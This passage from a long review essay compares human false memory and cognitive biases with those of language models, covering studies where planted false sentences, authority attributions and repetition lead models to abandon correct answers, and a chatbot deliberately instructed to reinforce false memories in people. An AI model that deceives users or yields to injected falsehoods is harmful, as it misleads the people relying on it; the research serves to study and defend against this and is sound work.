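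- With a false suggestion, 40 of the 50 who never noticed the sign recall the yield sign from the question and choose it. The other 10 guess, and 5 are right. Of the 50 who remember the stop sign, 14 assume that the experimenter must know better and choose the yield sign anyway. The total is 36 + 5 = 41.

To check whether a misleading suggestion damages the original memory, McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the suggested answer from the test. In their experiments, people saw slides of a theft that included, for example, a hammer, and then read an account that mentioned a screwdriver. The usual test offered a hammer and a screwdriver, while the modified test offered a hammer and a wrench. On the modified test, someone who had lost the memory of the hammer would have to guess, but someone who still remembered it and had only been swayed by the suggestion would choose the hammer. Misled people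 were right 37 percent of the time on the usual test, compared with 72 percent for people who were not misled. On the modified test, the figures were 72 and 75 percent, so any damage to the original memory was small.

### A chatbot as the interviewer

Language models can also plant false details in people. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group of 50 then went straight to the memory test. The other three groups of 50 first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of the five asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

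The survey group read the questions in an online form, and a second group got them from a chatbot with a fixed script. The third group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer, with instructions to reinforce the false details. When a participant accepted the false detail about a car, the chatbot said he was correct and that the camera had probably captured the car.

| Group | False details accepted at once | After a week |
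|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five critical answers, so 36.4 percent means an average of 1.82 false details per person. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users whom the chatbot misled, which is a different quantity. Over the week, the GPT-4 group's false memories held steady, as they stress, while the control group's nearly doubled, so the gap between the two shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

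The study shows the effect a chatbot can have when its developers tell it to confirm falsehoods. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would confirm them. The scripted chatbot gave no feedback, so praise from a fixed script might have worked as well as GPT-4's. McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection also applies. The memory test included direct questions, such as whether a robber had a tattoo, and a participant who had just heard from a "police chatbot" that the records mentioned one could say yes out of trust, without remembering it.

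### Words that were never on the list

A second kind of false memory arises without anyone suggesting anything false. In the word-list test, people study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", all related to a word that isn't on the list, here "sleep". They then judge whether each of a series of words was on the list. In the 1995 experiments by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott that made the test famous, people accepted these missing words, called critical lures, about as often as words they had studied.

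*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) gave this test and six others to GPT-4.1, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, all old models by the standards of autumn 2026. GPT-4.1 studied 120 words and recognised every studied word in the test. It also accepted 11.4 percent of the lures, compared with 5.3 percent of the other words it hadn't seen. The two smaller models rejected every lure.

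| Test | Pattern in people | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer study list | Recognition falls little or not at all | Accuracy fell |
| One item repeated | Recognition of the others doesn't suffer | Same |
| More facts about each item (the fan effect) | Accuracy falls | Fell from 99.1% to 91.5% |
| Nonsense strings instead of words | Accuracy falls | Fell from 99.4% to 96.8% |
| Position in the list | Recall is best for the first and last words | Perfect at every position |
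| Critical lures | Very often accepted | 11.4% accepted |
| Generalising to related material | Flexible | Measured by the same lures |

Cao and colleagues count five of the seven as human-like, all except the nonsense strings and the position in the list. Some of these verdicts are doubtful. They count a drop in recognition for longer lists as a match, although they write that it would depart from well-controlled human data. They count the nonsense strings as a difference, although accuracy moved in the human direction. The generalisation test isn't separate evidence, because it scores the same mistakes as the word-list test. The position test can't detect an effect in a model that gets every word right.

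The most informative result concerns the fan effect, in which recognition errors increase with the number of facts learned about each item. A model might read that the lawyer is in the park and the doctor is in the church, then be asked whether the lawyer is in the church. In a larger version with invented names, Cao and colleagues raised the number of facts about each item from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 still recognised nearly all the real pairs, but its acceptance of false pairings of familiar items rose from 16.9 to 52.5 percent. In a human experiment that they cite, false acceptances rose from 9 to 22 percent as the number of facts went from 1 to 4.

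### A claim against what the model learned

In these tests, the context window contained everything the model needed. But a planted claim often contradicts a fact that the model learned in training and that is still stored in its weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. To study it, they first have to check that the model learned the fact, since a model may accept a falsehood because it never learned the correct information.

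Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, did this with 10,932 medical questions and 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each multiple-choice question by itself and then asked it again with one false sentence in support of a wrong answer. Among the questions that the models had first answered correctly, they got this share wrong the second time:

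| Added text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| One false sentence, average of all types | 51.5% |
| One false sentence attributed to an authority, such as a guideline | 69.5% |
| One false sentence inventing an exception to a rule | 64.1% |
| A false sentence for every wrong answer and a true one for the right answer | 18.7% |

The sentences came in three versions: a neutral statement, a patient's own belief and an authority's claim. If the three versions were equally common, the first two averaged only about 43 percent, so the attribution made a large difference.

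Higher accuracy on medical questions didn't reliably protect a model from the false sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning answered 83.5 percent of the original questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning answered 81.3 percent. But the false sentence overturned 65.0 percent of Gemini's correct answers and 36.1 percent of GPT-5.4's.

### Who makes the claim and how

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, kept the falsehood constant and changed only its wording. They put the same false facts, such as London being the capital of France, into 19 forms and tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion weights. For each model they used only facts that it knew. They counted a claim as accepted if the model then answered "yes" to whether London is the capital and "no" to whether Paris is. Their measure was

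context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of times the model followed the claim and M the number of times it kept to what it had learned.

Models accepted false claims more often than average when the user phrased them as orders ("Remember that ..."), used formal language, appealed to authority or emotion, or took the tone one uses with a small child. They accepted claims less often when the user hedged with "might" or cited her brother as the source. Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families accepted false claims less often than smaller ones. Much of this seems sensible, since a reference book is a better source than a user's brother, but anyone can falsely attribute a claim to the World Factbook.

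In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed when each table came with a named source. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

Repetition could reverse this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models switched to preferring it over the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Identical tables from two different users produced a shift of about 34 points, but a single table naming both users as its source produced a shift of only about 6. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text and very little to the second source. People's belief also rises with repetition, and Schuster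 and colleagues cite research in which repetition outweighed the source's credibility. Instructing the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases did not restore their original preferences.

Because the people and buildings were invented, the models had no learned answers about them. The experiment therefore shows how repetition determines which of two conflicting passages a model accepts. It does not show whether a model that rejected London at the first mention would accept it by the tenth, which could be tested by repeating Du and colleagues' claims.

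### How plausible the claim is

A falsehood is plausible if it fits with the rest of what one knows. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. For a model that attributes the grooves to a boulder, the claim that Mars's gravity caused them could still be plausible.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models rate their belief in false versions of news stories from 1 to 5. The falsehoods were written at three levels of subtlety. Fabricated evidence raised GPT-5's average rating from 1.19 to 2.86 for the crudest falsehoods and from 1.94 to 3.91 for the subtlest. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the evidence. Evidence produced by an earlier method slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the subtle falsehoods.

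It is less clear that GPT-5 made a mistake. A model can't have learned much about a news story published after its training, and it should believe a claim more when several credible documents support it. Human experts judged 89.5 percent of the fabricated evidence credible. They rated the evidence while the models rated the claims, so the scores aren't comparable, but careful readers might well have been fooled too.

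Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided this problem by using only questions that all their models could answer. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, which are recent models, though stronger ones exist. Each question followed an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong answer. The models gave the false answer in most cases on every set of questions except FaithEval, whose claims are openly absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it least often. Only about a third of all the answers mentioned that the article conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

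In a second experiment, the models used such articles for practical tasks. They flagged the conflict in nearly every article with the lowest plausibility rating but in only about a quarter of those with the highest. But the same five models had supplied the ratings. A model that recognises an error will both rate the article as implausible and flag it, so the two measures partly overlap.

### What a model's error shows

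One of Luo and colleagues' questions concerns an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest. His blood pressure is very low, his neck veins are swollen and his heart sounds are inaudible, but his breath sounds are normal. The right step is pericardiocentesis, which drains the sac around the heart. The planted article recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs, on the grounds that breath sounds can seem normal early on. McCloskey and Zaragoza's distinction suggests a test in four steps:

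1. Ask the question in a fresh conversation. Suppose that the model answers "pericardiocentesis".
2. Ask it in another conversation, after the article. The model now answers "thoracentesis".
3. Start a third conversation without the article and ask again.
4. Bring the article back, but offer only pericardiocentesis and a wrong answer that the article doesn't mention.

At step 3 the model should give its first answer again, apart from random variation, because reading an article doesn't change its weights. This assumes that the assistant doesn't save notes between conversations and that the developer hasn't since trained it on the article. Researchers can therefore check the model's knowledge either before or after the false claim. The order matters with people because nobody can return a witness to the state she was in before the interview. Loftus and her critics disagreed about whether suggestion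 alters a person's stored memory, but suggestion in a conversation doesn't alter a model's trained knowledge.

Step 4 tests an open question. If the model chooses pericardiocentesis as reliably as in step 1, the article had only offered a more attractive answer. If it does worse, the model still has the knowledge, but the article has made it harder to use.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the false sentence overturned 51.5 percent of correct answers: 45.4 percent changed to the answer it supported and only 6.1 percent to other wrong answers, some of them probably by chance. That looks more like competition than general confusion. It isn't proof, because none of these studies removed the planted answer to see what the models would choose without it.

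Some models also resemble the people who remember the stop sign but defer to the experimenter. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, Gemini and Qwen sometimes gave answers that pointed out the conflict but still chose the false option. Gemini and the two open models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their replies to the user.

A model may have understood the task differently from the researchers. A question that follows a passage is usually a reading test, where the right answer is whatever the passage supports. FaithEval tests whether models stay faithful to a passage even if it claims that the moon is made of marshmallows. Luo and colleagues reused its questions but counted following the passage as a failure. Researchers could ask each question twice, once with "according to the article" and once with "in fact, whatever the article claims". A model that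 gives the false answer only in the first case has made no error. The second instruction would need careful wording, because Aydin's guardrail against planted claims backfired.

### When a model should accept the claim

A model that never let the prompt override its training would be useless for anything that had changed since. If a shop's owner tells it that customers now have 60 days to return goods, it should stop saying 30. Bayes' rule shows why this case differs from the chest wound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a source makes a given claim 90 percent of the time if it is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. Suppose also that the model's medical knowledge leaves a 5 percent chance that thoracentesis is right, while there is a 50 percent chance that the shop has changed its policy:

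P(thoracentesis is right | article) = 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

P(policy has changed | owner's message) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

The model should accept the owner's message and keep its own answer about the wound, but with less confidence. Accepting both claims would give the article too much weight, and rejecting both would be just as badly calibrated.

Some of the acceptances in these experiments were therefore reasonable. One of the more persuasive forms that Du and colleagues used was "Suppose London is the capital of France", and a model that accepts a supposition is doing what the user asked. Clinicians and other medical reviewers checked a sample of Zhou and colleagues' questions and found that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3 percent of cases. Changing the answer may have been defensible in some of the others.

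When a model can't tell whether a document is wrong or just newer than its training data, it can still say that the document conflicts with what it learned. If a doctor asks it to add the article on chest wounds to an emergency department's protocol, it could point out that the article contradicts standard treatment and ask where it came from. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but when it went ahead it was less likely to mention the conflict.

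## Where in training the biases come from

Models change their answers when a question is reworded and accept false claims attributed to an authority, much as people do. They may have learned these weaknesses from human writing. *The Silicon Psyche* (Canale and Thimmaraju, 2026) argues the strongest version of this claim, that by training on human text, models have inherited "not merely human knowledge but human psychological architecture". On this view, a model that learns to recognise a boss's order also learns to obey it, even when a fraudster wrote it.

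Canale and Thimmaraju describe several routes by which human biases could enter a model during training. Human text shows people complying with authority and hurrying when something is urgent, so a model that learns to predict such text picks up the same responses. Examples of human reasoning pass on people's shortcuts along with their logic. During fine-tuning, human raters reward answers that defer to authority. The paper's limitations section describes these findings as hypotheses, not experimental results, although the abstract reads as if tests had already supported the claim.

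Some researchers predict that authority, urgency and social pressure will sway models strongly, but that emotional language will have little effect because models have no real emotions. The prediction about emotional language doesn't follow from the claim that models absorb human vulnerabilities in training. If a model can learn obedience without ever having had a boss, it could also learn people's reactions to frightening words without feeling fear.

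The claim has testable consequences. Models with the same pretraining should share biases even if their fine-tuning differs. The biases should point in the same direction as people's, and text with fewer human errors should produce a less biased model. Models trained on similar text should also make similar errors, as all six did in Chandramouli and Gernand's test of gain and loss wording. But those models had also had similar fine-tuning, so the shared error could have come from either stage.

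### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to separate the stages. Both are far behind the models of autumn 2026, but the experiment required models whose developers had published the training data and methods. The fine-tuning is instruction tuning, in which a model learns from requests paired with example answers. OLMo's instruction data, Tulu-2, consists of dialogues, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

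Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases, including framing, by comparing a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a prompt that contained something likely to bias it. For 30 of the biases, the simplified score is:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral prompt and a₂ is the answer to the biasing one. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the human direction gives a positive score. Suppose a model allocates 50 percent of a factory's testing equipment to a project, but 70 percent when the prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. With k = −1, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29.

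Chance also affects training. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the order in which a model sees its examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. The researchers therefore ran each fine-tuning with three different seeds. Some biases varied a great deal between runs. OLMo's scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The three-run averages for all the biases correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A researcher who tests only one run may mistake a chance result for a stable bias.

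The main experiment, called cross-tuning, swapped the instruction data, so that OLMo also learned from Flan and T5 from Tulu-2. With three seeds for each combination, this produced 12 models. If instruction data determines the biases, models that share it should have similar scores. If pretraining does, the scores should follow the base model, meaning the model as it was before fine-tuning. For framing, they followed the base model:

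| Base model | Average after Tulu-2 | Average after Flan | Developer's own fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 (Tulu-2) |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 (Flan) |

All six OLMo runs had higher framing scores than all six T5 runs, whichever data they had learned from.

Itzhak and colleagues compared all the biases at once by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measuring the distances between points. Models with different base models were on average 12 percent farther apart than models with the same one. The difference was only 4 percent when models were grouped by instruction data, and about 1 percent when they were grouped at random. When the researchers used separate scores for each scenario, a clustering algorithm that was not given the models' origins grouped all but two of them by base model.

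Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. The experiment supports the claim about pretraining better than the claim about instruction tuning. A 12 percent difference in distance leaves a lot of variation within each group, and only some of it is due to the seeds. The finer analysis also found a smaller but statistically significant effect of instruction data.

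The fine-tuning was also much lighter than usual. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The last column of the table suggests that this mattered. T5 scored only 0.11 for framing after the light version of Flan, but the developer's version scored 0.44, which is higher than the developer's version of OLMo. For in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group), the T5 scores were 0.19 and 0.90. More thorough fine-tuning may change biases much more than the cross-tuning results suggest.

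A second comparison partly answers this objection. It used six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other groups had fully fine-tuned. These models also grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if the division by base model fits best, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

### Pretraining is more than human text

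Showing that a bias originates in pretraining doesn't show that the model inherited it from people. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size and internal design. Cross-tuning can show that the base model matters, but not which of these differences is responsible. Itzhak and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown, and mention the selection of text and how it is split into tokens as possible factors. Pretraining the same model on different collections of text would be a better test, but they considered it too expensive.

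The direction of some biases is also evidence against the idea that models simply inherit them from people. People tend to accept a logical argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable. On the study's measure of this belief bias for valid arguments, all six T5 runs scored positive and all six OLMo runs scored negative, whichever instruction data they were trained on. The base model determined the direction, but OLMo's bias was the opposite of the human one, so OLMo can't simply have copied it from people.

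The base models also didn't clearly show the biases before fine-tuning. OLMo's belief bias for valid arguments was 0.04 and T5's was −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. A simpler possibility is that the base models couldn't do the task and answered almost at random, in which case they would show little bias. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 percent, OLMo scored 28.6 percent and T5 23.0 percent.

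### Associations, familiar problems and human ratings

The word associations that may explain framing effects could come from text that contains no biased decisions. Accurate medical reports, for example, could teach a model to link "mortality" with warnings. The bias would still originate in pretraining, but finding and removing harmful training examples, as Itzhak and colleagues suggest, would do little to prevent it. Their approach might work if models copy people's bad decisions.

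Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, tested whether framing effects depend on language by turning decision scenarios into pure mathematics. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, both now old, had to calculate the expected values themselves. Wording had influenced their choices in the original scenarios, but in the mathematical versions both models found the options equivalent and expressed indifference every time, for both gains and losses.

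Payne concludes that the biases are tied to the language of a problem. Word associations could explain this result, but inheritance from people could explain it just as well, because people's framing effects also depend on words. The mathematical version also removed the story and made the models calculate, so vocabulary wasn't the only difference. A better test would keep the story and the calculation but replace "saved" and "die" with invented words defined in the prompt. If the framing effect disappeared, the associations of the usual words would be the likely cause.

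Models may also recognise a famous test, such as the disease problem, and repeat its published answers. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by writing gambles that resembled but didn't duplicate the classic ones. Itzhak and colleagues tested most biases with 200 newly generated management scenarios each, which makes word-for-word memory an unlikely explanation. A model could still recognise the structure of a famous problem in a new story.

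The third rival explanation is human preferences in fine-tuning. A model can learn deference from raters even if it didn't learn it in pretraining. Cross-tuning can't rule this out, because Tulu-2 and Flan contain example answers, not ratings. Canale and Thimmaraju count ratings as a route of inheritance, which makes their claim hard to refute because a bias from either stage would support it. But a habit learned in pretraining is different from one learned from ratings, which a developer could change without changing the pretraining text.

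### Looking for biases inside the models

If a model has a stable bias, researchers might be able to find it in the model's activations. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, first measured how GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B behaved, none of them a current leading model. They gave each model two versions of every item, for example with and without a misleading detail, or with the options in a different order:

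| Group of biases | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Average shift in an answer on a scale from 0 to 100% | −4.3 points | −7.7 points | −2.7 points |
| Information processing | Choices that depended on the order of two items | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Correct refusals to guess from a stereotype | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | Choice of the first option (36.8% expected by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

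The judgment figure pools 30 biases, including framing. These biases may push answers in different directions, so a small average can hide larger shifts. About 20 percent of individual judgments moved by more than 10 points. Huang and colleagues list framing under information processing, but their test of that group measured only the effect of order. The study therefore gives no separate estimate of how strongly framing affected these models.

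Next, they trained probes on Llama and Qwen. A probe is a simple program that uses a model's activations to try to tell two conditions apart. The first probes were more than 99 percent accurate, but only one condition included an instruction to think objectively, and the probes had learned to detect that instruction. In the improved version, both prompts contained advice. One encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut, for instance that options listed first may deserve closer attention, and the other told it not to. The probes still averaged 97.8 percent accuracy.

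That number measures how well the probes identified which advice the model had been given, not whether they could detect a biased decision. Advice to trust a shortcut and advice to distrust it differ in meaning, so a model that understands both will represent them differently even if it follows neither. A more convincing test would use a single prompt that produces biased answers in some runs and unbiased ones in others, and check whether a probe can predict from the activations which kind will follow.

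Finally, Huang and colleagues steered the two models by changing their activations, h:

h′ = h − αv

Here v is the average difference in activations between the two kinds of advice, and α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent. The researchers chose those settings from 93 combinations of strength and location per model, with 100 test items for each group of biases, so the benefit may be smaller on new items.

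Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned for one group of biases worked about as well on the others. By contrast, different emotion vectors changed Claude's behaviour in opposite ways. If steering a model in almost any direction reduces bias, the researchers probably haven't isolated the cause of the bias. Steering may just disrupt the model's usual way of answering. Qwen's performance on 25 other tests fell by 19 percentage points with the settings for judgment biases, which fits this explanation. Llama's fell by less than one point on average, so general damage can't easily explain why its bias decreased.

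All three models showed the biases, so Huang and colleagues think the biases come from regularities in the training data. But the models also share a general design and similar stages of training, and the study didn't vary any of these. Its account of response biases is also inconsistent. The main text attributes them to training on human ratings, while an appendix suggests that the preference for the first option may come from learning to predict the next word.

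### How reasoning training fits in

Ge and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that the biases come from pretraining. Reasoning models handled the gain and loss versions of a gamble more consistently than conversational ones, and the difference also appeared between two models with the same pretraining, Olmo-3-7B Think and Olmo-3-7B Instruct. Ge and colleagues estimated how reliably each model chose the option it seemed to value more, on a scale capped at 1,000. When the odds were stated outright, Think scored 1,000 for both gains and losses, while Instruct scored 215 for gains and 121 for losses.

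Ge and colleagues compared snapshots from different stages of training and saw no systematic effect from training on preferred answers or from later reinforcement learning. They suggest that the two models diverged at the first stage of fine-tuning, when each learned from different example answers. This is also some evidence against human preferences as the source of these differences, but it is little evidence about deference to authority, which the gambles didn't test.

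The contradiction with cross-tuning is smaller than it looks, because how much a factor matters depends on how much it varies. Tulu-2 and Flan differ in format, but neither is designed to train a model to work through problems at length. Swapping them may have little effect even if a larger change in fine-tuning would have a large one. Ge and colleagues also varied the payoffs of their gambles, not just the wording.

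Reasoning training may also leave the learned associations in place and give the model a way to override them by calculating. In Payne's result, GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also became indifferent once it had to work out the expected values, which is consistent with this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior is consistent with it too, since the model chose consistently in gambles with stated payoffs but its advice wavered in scenarios that mostly lacked them.

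Cross-tuning could test this explanation. Researchers could take two base models with different framing scores and train a conversational version and a reasoning version of each. They would then give all four versions the same facts in gain and loss wording, once allowing them to reason first and once instructing them to answer immediately. If reasoning training only overrides the bias, the wording should have little effect on the reasoning versions when they can work through the problem, but they should return to their base model's pattern when they have to answer immediately.

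## What makes a comparison between people and models fair

Many of the human comparisons so far were uneven. The students who answered the gain and loss scenarios always saw the gain versions first. Zhang and colleagues collected advice from models, but nobody asked human advisers for the same advice. Aydin's quiz for people didn't measure the errors that the model test measured. Even when people and models get the same questions, other problems can make a comparison unfair.

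### A thousand answers from one respondent

Asking 1,000 people a question shows how answers vary among people, while asking one model 1,000 times shows only how much that model's answers vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a single participant who reads 40 sentences. Treating the 40 answers as 40 participants is called pseudoreplication, and it makes a result look more certain than it is.

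The choice of scenarios matters for the same reason. Suppose that a model's framing gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A researcher collects 1,000 answers per wording to estimate the average gap across scenarios of this kind:

| Design | Standard error from random answers | Standard error from the choice of scenarios | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 1,000 runs per wording | 2.2 points | 20/√1 = 20 points | 20.1 points |
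| 25 scenarios, 40 runs each per wording | 2.2 points | 20/√25 = 4 points | 4.6 points |

The combined error with one scenario would stay at about 20 points even after a million runs. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports 3,280 responses from several families of models, but all were responses to one of two prompts. Models chose option B 4.3 percent of the time with one prompt and 68.8 percent with the other. Chance can't explain that gap, but a different pair of prompts might produce a much smaller one.

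### Famous test items

Even occasional recognition of the disease problem would distort a model's results. Suppose a model has a framing gap of 10 points on items it does not recognise, but repeats the published 50-point gap on items it does. If it recognises 40 percent of the items, the measured gap is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 points, which is wrong for both kinds of item.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, looked for this with gpt-oss-120B, an open model well behind the frontier. The prompt either named the psychology experiment or presented it as a routine task. The content was either the textbook version or a new one with the same structure, such as a fictional logistics failure instead of an epidemic. The framing gaps were:

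| | Textbook problem | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment not named | 2 points | 2 points |
| Experiment named | 62 points | 79 points |

The model showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. It can't just have recalled the published figures, because the gap between the two wordings was larger with new content. Bose suggests that the model may have learned what result a framing experiment should produce and answered to match. But each version used a single scenario, and when the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model nearly always chose the sure option under both wordings, so a framing effect would have been hard to detect.

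Llama 3.3 70B gave a clearer sign of memory in Bose's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model followed the group in 46.2 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment and told it to be agreeable, but in only 3.8 percent when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines.

Other evidence about memorisation is more reassuring. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), paraphrasing or anonymising the materials of two studies changed four models' scores for reproducing human behaviour by at most 5.2 percentage points. Two models usually recognised the Trust Game, a well-known economics experiment, but failed to reproduce its results. However, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that paraphrasing counters word-for-word memory, but that detecting more diffuse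 memorisation requires genuinely new material.

New material can change the task, though. Bose also tested anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. On the index used, 0 means no pull and 1 means the estimate equals the anchor. For general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0. For invented quantities it scored between 0.90 and 1.01, compared with about 0.49 for people in earlier research. But nobody can know an invented quantity, so the anchor was the only information available and using it may have been sensible. A fair new item has to be a question that people and models haven't seen before, on a subject they know something about.

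### Changes of format

Lin cites research in which models' moral judgments changed when "(A)" replaced the label "Case 1". Lin also describes a study in which GPT-4 seemed unable to work out whether a character in a story knew something, but succeeded when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. The original format had measured GPT-4's tendency to avoid definite answers rather than its understanding.

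A framing experiment therefore needs to know how often answers change when the frame stays the same. Imagine 100 decisions in which a model sees a change of frame and, separately, a harmless change of format:

| Change | Sure option to gamble | Gamble to sure option | Total changes | Net shift towards the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to loss wording | 27 | 3 | 30 | 24 |
| Letters to numbers as option labels | 13 | 12 | 25 | 1 |

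Reporting only the 30 changes would overstate the effect of the frame, because changing the format alone produces 25. Subtracting 25 from 30 would understate it, because the changes caused by format mostly cancel out, while those caused by the frame don't.

*Framing Matters* (2026) used paraphrases as this kind of baseline for six model families. Narration that reflected particular values changed answers 21.3 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but vivid narration changed them no more often than paraphrasing. Vividness could still have an effect, since a count of changes doesn't show their direction.

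Average accuracy can also hide unstable answers. A model that correctly answers three of five versions of every question is 60 percent accurate, but it gets no question right in all five versions. *FramingQA* (2026) found a similar pattern in open models with up to 70 billion parameters, which sometimes had moderate accuracy but almost no consistency across framings and phrasings.

### People who never change their minds

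In the 1981 disease problem, the share choosing the sure program fell from 72 to 22 percent under loss wording. But each student saw only one version, so these figures don't reveal how many would have switched. If 100 people answered both versions and produced the same percentages, the numbers could lie anywhere between these extremes:

| Choices | Fewest switches | Most switches |
|---|---|---|
| Sure program both times | 22 | 0 |
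| Gamble both times | 28 | 6 |
| Sure program for "saved", gamble for "die" | 50 | 72 |
| Gamble for "saved", sure program for "die" | 0 | 22 |

Between 6 and 50 people would be unaffected by the wording. A model that chose the sure program in 72 percent of runs would match the group's percentage, but it would be a single respondent that often changed its answer. The human figure may come largely from people with steady preferences, some for the sure program and some against it.

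Giving both versions to the same people narrows the range of possible switching rates. *No group differences in Traditional Economics Measures of loss aversion* gave both to people with and without bipolar disorder. Across the two groups, 66.67 percent chose the gamble under loss wording and 36.11 percent under gain wording, so at least 30.56 percent must have changed their choice. The researchers also recorded who switched, and the share who did is the figure to compare with a model's. But one problem isn't enough to label a person susceptible, because *All framing effects are not created equal* found poor agreement between two classic measures of framing.

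### Equal scores from different mistakes

In the digit-span test, a person sees a list of digits and tries to repeat it. If the list is 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1, a respondent who stops after 3 1 0 3 4 and one who writes 3 1 0 3 4 7 3 1 get the same failing score, although the first left out the end of the list and the second got a single digit wrong.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared such mistakes in 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, across ten memory tasks. Besides digit span, the tasks included recognising previously seen words, tracking where characters lived as they moved, retelling a story, and describing routes on a map from memory.

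With ordinary instructions, the models were nearly perfect on every task. All nine could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. To get mistakes worth comparing, the researchers told the models to imitate a person with limited memory. In a separate condition, they made the models answer from at most four short notes. The notes brought the models' scores much closer to people's on digit span, but the mistakes still differed:

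| Respondents | Wrong answers with the right number of digits | Chance of an error straight after an error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 71.2% |
| Models told to imitate limited memory | 87% | 56.1% |
| Models working from four notes | Often too short | 94.1% |

The models imitating people usually reproduced the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do. The 87 percent figure describes models imitating forgetting, not a weakness of their own. It may also depend heavily on the few models whose digit-span scores became more human-like because of the instruction.

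### Human errors that appeared and faded

Older studies of reasoning also sorted wrong answers by type. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 200 newly written puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The cooker costs $80, but many people would subtract $40 from $200 and say $160.

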